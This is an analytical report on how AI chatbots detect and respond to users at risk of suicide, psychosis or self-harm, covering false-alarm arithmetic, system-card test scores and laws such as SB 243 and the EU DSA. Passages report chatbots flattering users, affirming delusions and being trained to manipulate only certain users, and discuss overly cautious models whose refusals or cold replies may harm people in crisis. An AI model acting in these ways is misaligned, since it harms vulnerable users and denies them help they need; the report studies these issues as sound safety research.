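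OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in feature for adults. The user names another adult, who has to accept the role. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm has come up, but doesn't see any of the chat. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not match what the user is going through. Users have to sign up in advance, as with self-exclusion from gambling, and someone who has never been suicidal has little reason to do so.

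OpenAI has continued to extend these features. Since August 2026, it has automatically placed anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom it estimates to be under 18, in the version described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026). It also extended parents' alerts to eating disorders. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced two more changes in late October: age prediction now keeps checking for new signals, and ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence. Other new rules apply without detecting who is at risk. ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons, even when the question looks harmless, and will give all users less detail about past mass attacks.

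OpenAI passed more than 200 cases to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Constantin. It has treated suicide differently, saying in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that they knew of no company that referred such cases to the police.

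### Safety summaries

Someone might tell ChatGPT on Monday that life is not worth living and on Thursday, in a new chat, ask a question about a medicine. The question seems harmless without the earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries" that give ChatGPT this context. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short factual notes about earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It can then withhold details, try to calm the situation or point the user to help.

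OpenAI reports that its May updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The summaries matter mainly for the gains across conversations, because in a single conversation the model already has the earlier messages.

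These percentages measure how often the model gave the response OpenAI wanted in internal tests that imitated high-risk situations. They do not measure how many real users the system recognised, or whether any of them were safer as a result. OpenAI also leaves out the starting rates. If a 50% improvement means 50% more safe responses, the rate could have risen from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. It could not have started above 67%, since the new rate cannot exceed 100%.

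In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a note can affect the user's later conversations. The work covers only self-harm and harm to others, so someone who spends weeks building a delusion with ChatGPT but threatens nobody would apparently get no note.

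### Why most alarms are false

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of all other people it correctly leaves alone. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are real cases, which also depends on how common cases are:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

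Each week, 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people in every million. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of them, but it would also flag 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. Only 12% of the flagged users would be real cases. If the same detector were used to predict who will die by suicide within a year, at a rate of 9 per 100,000, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

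| What the detector looks for, among a million users | Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent this week (1,500 people) | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Suicidal planning or intent this week (1,500 people) | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| Death by suicide within a year (90 people) | 99% | 81 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Death by suicide within a year (90 people) | 99.9% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

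OpenAI's actual detector probably has a specificity above 99%. At exactly 99%, it would flag about 1% of users every week even if nobody were suicidal, nearly seven times the share OpenAI reported. However, OpenAI has not published the detector's error rates, and it may instead have corrected its count for false alarms. In a footnote to the count, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

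False alarms also accumulate. If every unaffected user had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each week, 41% of them would have at least one within a year. In practice, the same people, such as crime novelists and nurses, would probably get repeated false alarms.

If human reviewers then checked the flagged users, recognising 90% of the real cases and dismissing 90% of the false alarms, the PPV would rise from 12% to 55%, but they would miss a tenth of the real cases the detector had caught. Among 800 million users, the first detector would flag about 9 million people a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 19,000 full-time staff. A small team can manage Trusted Contact because the feature covers only people who have opted in.

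Whether a PPV of 12% is good enough depends on how ChatGPT responds when a user is flagged. There are about seven false alarms for every real case, so a response does more good than harm only if it helps a person in crisis at least seven times as much as it hurts someone who is not in crisis. Showing a helpline number probably meets that condition, but sending the police to someone's home might not.

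### Recognising distress and predicting death

OpenAI's features attempt the easier of the two tasks in the table, recognizing distress that a user is expressing now. A person who writes about a suicide plan has already supplied much of the evidence for this. Predicting whether that person will die by suicide within a year is harder, because the outcome may depend on a job, an argument or a prescription that nobody yet knows about. Far more users show signs of planning or intent each week than die by suicide, so even perfect recognition of distress would not identify those who will die.

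*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance. Prediction had not improved over those 50 years. However, most of the studies tested one factor at a time, and on average they followed people for nearly ten years. The results are therefore weak evidence about a system that combines many signals to judge someone's risk over the next few hours.

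Combining signals helps, but the rarity of suicide remains a problem. Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues reviewed 64 statistical models in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). Most were good at ranking people by risk, but usually no more than 1% of the people they flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. Machine learning has not solved the problem. Spittal and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms that used health records, and found that the algorithms had classified as low-risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed treatment for self-harm.

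Based on this kind of evidence, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells staff in its 2022 guideline on self-harm not to use risk scales to predict suicide or decide who should get treatment, and not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. Staff should instead ask what each person needs. The guideline was written for health and social care, but a chatbot that responds carefully to anyone who mentions suicide is consistent with it. Reserving careful answers for users with a high score would go against its reasoning, since many of the people who later died would have received ordinary answers.

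Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Saltz and Leibowicz quote him when explaining why clinicians disagree about risk labels. A person labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and someone labelled high-risk may no longer be in distress and may be harmed by unnecessary psychiatric intervention.

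### What conversations add

Supporters of detection can reply that a chatbot has much better information than the older studies had. A hospital record might contain a diagnosis and the date of an earlier attempt, while a chat can show that a person feels like a burden or has lost touch with friends, both of which Saltz and Leibowicz list as warning signs. They also note that people can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation. A chatbot can follow such changes between appointments, when a clinic cannot.

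Recent evidence supports part of this reply. OpenAI's gains in May 2026 suggest that earlier messages contain information a model can use to respond more safely. In the 30-day simulation by Sterna and colleagues, some models recognised developing psychosis within a week, though others never did. But the people in these tests were fictional, so nobody could check whether a warning came before a real suicide attempt.

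Even with richer signals, the rarity of serious mental illness would lead to many false alarms. If a model classified both ill and healthy ChatGPT users with 80% accuracy, which some models achieve on psychiatric interviews, and 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, only about 1 in 360 flagged users would be a real case. Most AI systems also lack access to users' medical histories, which can include earlier suicide attempts, among the strongest predictors of suicide.

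*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that OpenAI's alerts to parents miss some very clear signs of risk. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. During weeks of other testing with hundreds of prompts, the testers received four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

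That conclusion goes further than the test allows. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had been linked for less time. The new accounts were also free, while the two that produced alerts were paid. Still, some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for long enough, which is worrying for parents who rely on the feature. The institute receives some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence (Youth AI Safety Institute, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026).

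Age prediction did no better in the same assessment. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version during many days of testing, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

### What false alarms cost

OpenAI could catch more users at risk by making its detectors more sensitive, but this would also disturb more users who are fine. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025, some of whom had set off safety systems. When one user mentioned a feeling to ChatGPT, it rerouted the conversation, the tone changed abruptly, and a blue badge appeared under the answer. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the user said, and compared the change to a punishment. Another reported that filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female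 sexual health.

The interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, because Eom and colleagues recruited from online communities devoted to AI companionship. They also accepted participants' own accounts of their circumstances, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Even when the detector correctly flags someone in real distress, the response fails if that person experiences the safer model as a rejection.

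Some participants preferred less intrusive interventions. One contrasted ChatGPT's rerouting with the fixed banners in Google's Gemini, which add a warning without changing the tone of the conversation. A false alarm would do much less harm with a banner, but a banner doesn't stop the model from giving a harmful answer.

Ending the conversation is riskier. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off someone in a crisis may itself be harmful, and that showing them a phone number doesn't replace helping them plan how to stay safe. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", putting the patient directly in touch with the next source of help. Trusted Contact is closer to this than a helpline number, but a mistaken message could frighten a relative or reveal a problem the user wanted to keep private.

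Detection also requires people to give up some privacy. The system has to analyse intimate conversations, the summaries preserve part of them, and human reviewers look at some cases. One interview participant supported age limits but objected to OpenAI's use of Persona because it would attach names and birth dates to accounts. Others had resigned themselves to the loss of privacy because they valued their companions more.

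Unwelcome responses can reduce detection, because users who come to expect them may stop confiding in the chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people already hide suicidal thoughts from professionals for fear of being hospitalised against their will. Suppose a detector identifies 90% of the suicidal people who tell ChatGPT about their plans. If a fifth of those people decide to keep quiet, it will identify only 72% of the original group, and those who keep quiet will also miss any comfort the conversation might have given them.

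### When the usual answer is the wrong one

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that no one way of answering can be safe for everyone. If they are right, detecting users at risk matters more. A language model learns from the writing of a whole population, so its most likely answers tend to suit people who interpret words in the usual way, which some psychiatric patients do not. Most readers would take "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request, but a person with paranoia might take it as an order to kill themselves.

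The main example is a man with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. Most people who wrote this would be describing a real threat, so advice to call the police or go into hiding would be sensible. For this man, the same advice would confirm a delusion. He might well approve of the advice, so his feedback would not reveal the mistake.

Training a model to be truthful does not fully solve the problem, because the model usually cannot check whether, for example, a cartel is pursuing a user. Psychiatrists also rely on facial expression and tone of voice, which text leaves out. Even when a belief is clearly false, a psychiatrist may acknowledge how much it matters to the patient, test it against reality or gently change the subject. The right choice varies between patients, and playing along is the only response generally considered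 harmful. In OpenAI's published example of a good answer, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but states that no aircraft can do that. This is a reasonable default, but if the right response depends on the patient, it would still be wrong for some.

The argument is a good reason to distrust averages. A style of answering that helped 99.9% of ChatGPT's 800 million users would look excellent in almost any test, even if it harmed the other 800,000. The argument is less convincing as a claim about what training can achieve. The models that Aquilina and colleagues tested differed greatly in how often they affirmed delusions, so developers can change how a model usually answers. Some answers also suit both kinds of reader. A chatbot could ask the man what has happened, whether he is safe, how he has been sleeping and whether someone he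 trusts is nearby, all of which would be useful to ask whether or not the cartel exists.

Garcia and colleagues propose certifying chatbots for psychiatric use in stages, for particular settings, with the option of going back a step if problems appear. A clinic could do this because it knows who its patients are, but OpenAI doesn't have that information, and many people in a first psychotic episode have no diagnosis that it could look up. ChatGPT would have to detect from the conversation that a person was interpreting its answers in an unusual way, and it would often be wrong. That is a reason to begin with responses that do little harm when they are mistaken, such as a follow-up question that a healthy user can answer in a few seconds, rather than a message to a relative, which can't be taken back.

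## What safety targets count, in company tests and in law

OpenAI judged its safety summaries by how often ChatGPT gave the reply the company wanted. Of the four quantities a safety target could count, this is the least direct measure of harm.

| What a target could count | How to measure it | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies in hard test conversations | Send a model difficult messages and grade its replies | How often such conversations happen |
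| Poor replies in real traffic | Grade a sample of real conversations | What happens to the users afterwards |
| Users who end up worse off | Follow users and record changes in their health | How many would have got worse anyway |
| Excess cases in the population | Compare users with similar people who had no chatbot or a different one | Which individuals the product harmed |

Companies publish test scores for most new models and occasionally publish figures from real conversations. None appears to publish how many of its users become psychotic or attempt suicide.

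### Three measurements of one update

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI compared the new version with older ones in three ways. Software graded replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each type of problem, the company estimated how often poor replies occurred in real use, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies.

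| | Acceptable replies in hard tests, August and October versions | Fall in failures in those tests | Fall in poor replies in real traffic | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27%, then 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, then 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, then 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

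The rise from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety document released with the model, explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Choosing cases this way makes almost any new model look better. If two equally good models each fail in a random 10% of conversations, and a tester keeps only the conversations in which the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 90%. Some of the improvement must be real, though, because OpenAI also found fewer poor replies in user traffic.

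The traffic figures are closer to what users experience, but OpenAI gave only the percentage fall, not the rate before or after. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had been getting a poor reply each week, a 65% fall would leave 42,000 still getting one, compared with 4,200 if the starting rate had been 1%.

Clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated graders did. One would expect larger ones, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, which was more validating than even the first version of GPT-5. The two groups of conversations may have differed, or the software may grade leniently.

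The clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time, about what one would expect if each independently made the right judgement 85% of the time. If experts are that uncertain, a company that raises its score from 92% to 95% may be following its own rules more closely without giving better replies.

### When tests and traffic disagree

A model can do worse in tests but better with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in tests on emotional reliance. It did better in an A/B test with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. GPT-5.1 Instant also did slightly worse on mental health in tests and slightly better with real users, but that improvement could easily have been chance. Poor replies in sensitive conversations are so rare that an ordinary A/B test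 measures them imprecisely.

The test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. Few real conversations are like that, but the person in most danger may well be having one. A target based on average traffic would give that person almost no weight, and one based on these tests would provide little information about other users.

OpenAI has not made either measurement a safety target in the strict sense of a level it commits to meeting. In October 2025 it promised to run the new tests on future models but set no score that they had to reach. GPT-5.1 Instant came out the next month and scored slightly lower than the October model on both mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI does use thresholds for some other dangers. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model that reaches a defined level of skill at cyberattacks must have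 extra safeguards, even when only OpenAI's own staff use it.

### System cards in 2026

The Astra card, from September, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on hard conversations drawn from real use. Astra did at least as well in every safety category and better in all six sets of tests for users under 18, which include self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. In some tests, the conversation as a whole reveals that the user may be suicidal or violent, but no single message does. Astra also refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI warns that error rates in these tests don't represent average traffic and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

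Scores can also change quickly. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported mental health test scores of 68.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 91.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, released a month later.

Anthropic's 2026 results were more mixed. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai, had largely dealt with the problem. In September Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The system prompt helped again. (Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains about their successors.)

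A correction to claude.ai's system prompt protects that site's users, but not people who use another company's app built on the same model, because that app has its own prompt. OpenAI runs its main tests without the safeguards it adds around the model, so the scores do not measure what ChatGPT users would get. A useful target would have to specify both the product and the model.

Google has published less. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, listed changes from the previous model in broad categories such as text safety, tone and unjustified refusals, with no separate result for mental health.

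### From a score to a number of people

Suppose 1.2 million people a week have suicidal conversations with ChatGPT and 5% of them, or 60,000, get a poor reply. A model that cut the share to 1% would reduce the number to 12,000. If twice as many people then had such conversations, 24,000 would get a poor reply, although the model's score had not changed.

The number of people affected by a chatbot's poor replies depends on how many people use it as well as on the quality that a score measures. ChatGPT's user base grew by half in roughly a year, so if the share of users in crisis stayed the same, the rate of poor replies had to fall by a third to keep the same number of people receiving them. But a company could meet a target for that number alone by driving suicidal users to another chatbot.

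It also matters whether a score applies to replies or to people. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of test requests that involved a clear risk. If failures were independent, someone who made 50 such requests would have about an even chance of getting at least one bad reply. In practice failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so most people would get none and a few would get many, which the average alone would not show.

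### What the laws require

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026, and its broad definition of them probably covers ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, they must report the number of crisis referrals they made to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.

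As a bill, SB 243 would have required companies to restrict addictive features and report incidents of suicidal thinking among young users, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. Referrals to crisis services are easier to count than these incidents, but the total is hard to interpret. A chatbot that refers half of its 1,000,000 suicidal users and one that refers all of its 500,000 would both report 500,000 referrals. If the total rose the next year, the cause could be more distress, better detection or more false alarms. Regulators would also need to know how many users were in crisis and how many of those referred contacted the service.

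Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026, which take effect in January 2027. Both also restrict ways of keeping minors in a conversation, such as having the chatbot act hurt when a teenager wants to leave. This is a rule about the product, like a stake limit in gambling, so a regulator can check whether a company follows it without identifying vulnerable teenagers or proving that anyone came to harm.

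The European Union has one law that resembles the individual-vulnerability account and another closer to the population-level account. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break this rule without intending to. The ban could apply to a chatbot that learned to manipulate only certain users, as the ones trained by Williams, Carroll and colleagues did. It fits the April 2025 version of GPT-4o less well, because that model flattered everybody. It also might not protect someone like the Danish student, who had no history of mental illness. A related ban on purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques covers all users, but a company that had only trained a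 model on user approval could argue that it had no such purpose. Neither ban requires anyone to measure how often harm occurs.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to requiring that. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including serious harm to people's mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them. The law sets no maximum rate of harm. Each company must identify its own risks, and the European Commission judges whether it has done enough.

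The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine". *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks, submit to independent audits and share data. It had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

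The designation may leave out the conversations that matter most for mental health. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that it covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and not the part that talks. A person could discuss suicide with ChatGPT all night without triggering a web search. Calling ChatGPT a platform, however, would have given OpenAI some protection from liability. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of the open questions to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the company. If the Commission interprets the duties broadly, the data access rules could let outside researchers study excess risk, which no American state law yet requires anyone to estimate.

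### Following the user instead of the chatbot

Neither the company tests nor these laws show what happens to people after a conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) compares judging a chatbot by its worst outputs to offering help with alcohol only to drinkers who already have jaundice. A person can lose sleep, withdraw from friends and become steadily more certain of a strange idea even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. Two people can also write similar messages when one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, so even a perfect reading of the text would miss some harm.

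They propose that researchers ask users, after a conversation, how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and later ask how they slept. Changes in these measures are much more common than psychosis or suicide, so they are far easier to study. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of users who sleep badly, a company would need about 15,000 people in each of two groups, compared with the 11 million needed to detect a 13% difference in suicides. But nobody has established how often a bad night's sleep or a hardened belief leads to an illness.

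Morrin and colleagues also want doctors to report suspected cases to a surveillance system. Patients could consent to donate their chats, and researchers could link these to health records that show hospital admissions, changes of medication and self-harm. They hope this will move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Reports of suspected cases are not enough on their own, because they leave out people who used the chatbot and stayed well. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with doctors' reports of side effects, which are useful for finding new dangers but not for measuring how common they are. To estimate a rate, the system would also need records of users never suspected of having a problem.

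The plan's most valuable part may be a pool of volunteers for supervised experiments. Researchers could measure how different levels of sycophancy, or different ways of ending a conversation, affect them. These results would be harder to game than a fixed set of test prompts, which stop being a fair test once developers train models on them.

### Can benefits to many justify grave risk to a few?

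Even a reliable count of harm would not settle how much harm is acceptable. Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care about the use of chatbots for well-being. They found it useful to compare these tools with medicines. The maker of an over-the-counter drug guarantees specific, proven relief, while the maker of a nutritional supplement promises only that people will generally feel better. The experts thought a responsible designer should at least be able to identify a tool's "active ingredient", the proven mechanism by which it helps. None of them considered a tool responsibly designed if it lacked one, and Cooper and colleagues give the example of ordinary ChatGPT when people use it to relieve stress.

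The experts disagreed about whether it is acceptable for a chatbot that helps many people to endanger a few. Most of those from medicine, health policy and health technology thought it was, comparing chatbots to drugs dangerous enough to require a prescription. A psychiatric nurse practitioner gave the example of lamotrigine, a bipolar disorder drug that she estimated causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about 1 patient in 1,000. Others, mainly from ethics and human-centred design, had strong reservations. One asked whether "for most people, it's fine" was the best standard available after a teenager's death.

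The comparison with lamotrigine justifies less than its supporters suggest. Patients take the drug for a severe illness, after a warning, and have a prescriber who will stop it if a rash appears. The patient who takes the risk also stands to benefit. With a chatbot, one user may get help with an essay while another becomes delusional, and no company can tell either of them the odds because nobody knows them. The risk that is reasonable for a sick patient is also far too high for a mass product. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1.2 million serious reactions among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

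A drug regulator would not accept a dangerous impurity that the manufacturer could remove, however many people the drug helped. Sycophancy resembles such an impurity if a less flattering chatbot would be about as useful. A chatbot's benefits are a stronger reason to accept risks that no design can eliminate. Any chatbot that discusses suicide will sometimes say the wrong thing, but it could still save more lives than one that doesn't.

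### Benefits and the cost of caution

A target that counts only poor replies can reward a company for making its product less helpful. Suppose, using invented rates, that among the 1.2 million people in suicidal conversations discussed earlier, 1 in 1,000 of those who get a poor reply attempts suicide because of it, and a good reply prevents an attempt by 1 in 10,000 of those who get one. The company could reduce poor replies from 5% to 1% either by improving the model or by making it so cautious that its good replies help only half as much.

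| Each week | Original model | Improved model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who get a poor reply | 60,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Attempts caused | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Attempts prevented | 114 | 119 | 59 |
| Net attempts prevented | 54 | 107 | 47 |

Both new models score 99% instead of 95%, but the cautious one leads to about seven more attempts a week than the original. A target for excess cases would reveal the difference.

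Some evidence suggests that caution can do this kind of harm. Ending psychotherapy early is associated with worse outcomes, and callers to crisis lines often improve during the call. Morrin and colleagues cite these findings as a reason to study abrupt refusals before assuming they are safe, but acknowledge that the findings do not prove any chatbot's rule harmful. OpenAI and Anthropic both test whether their models refuse harmless requests, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 did so 0.075% of the time. These tests would not detect a model that answers every message but sounds cold to a frightened person.

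Experts also disagree about whether to keep some people away from these tools altogether. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, Arthur Kleinman argues for restricting the use of AI for mental health among people with psychotic disorders and those at risk of suicide. Holly Dubois replies, in effect, that this would deprive people who already have too little care, since more than half of American counties have no psychiatrist. She cites a service that enrolled more than 10,000 patients with serious mental illness as evidence that such people can benefit. But that service combined software with human care by text, phone and video, so its record is weak evidence about an unsupervised chatbot. Daniel Barron would decide task by task, allowing a chatbot to explain good sleep habits to a patient with schizophrenia but not to make a diagnosis. That seems the most workable position,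 though it is easier to apply in a clinic than on ChatGPT, where a user asking about sleep habits may start to describe hearing voices at night in the same conversation.

The benefits are as hard to count as the harms. The academy's report mentions a survey in which 3% of young Replika users said the app had helped prevent suicidal thoughts. They may be right, but a user's belief that a chatbot helped is no stronger evidence of cause than a family's belief that it did harm. A fair target would measure benefits and harms against the same comparison group.

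### Privacy and linked records

Outcome data would be among the most sensitive data that any company or researcher holds. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, breaches in 2023 exposed more than 133 million health records. In one incident, the mental health company Cerebral improperly shared 3.1 million users' self-assessments with advertisers. Many people who willingly share fitness tracker data avoid mental health apps because they worry about privacy. A surveillance system could also stop suicidal users from confiding in a chatbot, as intrusive detection could.

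Morrin and colleagues would require researchers to get consent, collect as little data as possible, store names separately and work only in secure facilities. They would also anonymise the data, which is difficult for chats. A transcript that mentions someone's job, divorce and sister's illness can identify them even with the name removed. It also contains information about the sister, who did not agree to take part.

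To estimate excess cases, however, researchers would need only each account's record of versions and use, matched to later diagnoses and deaths, and not the transcripts. If people consented before the company randomly assigned them a version, refusals would make the sample smaller and less typical but would not bias the comparison between versions. Only people who wanted to help explain a particular case would need to share their chats.
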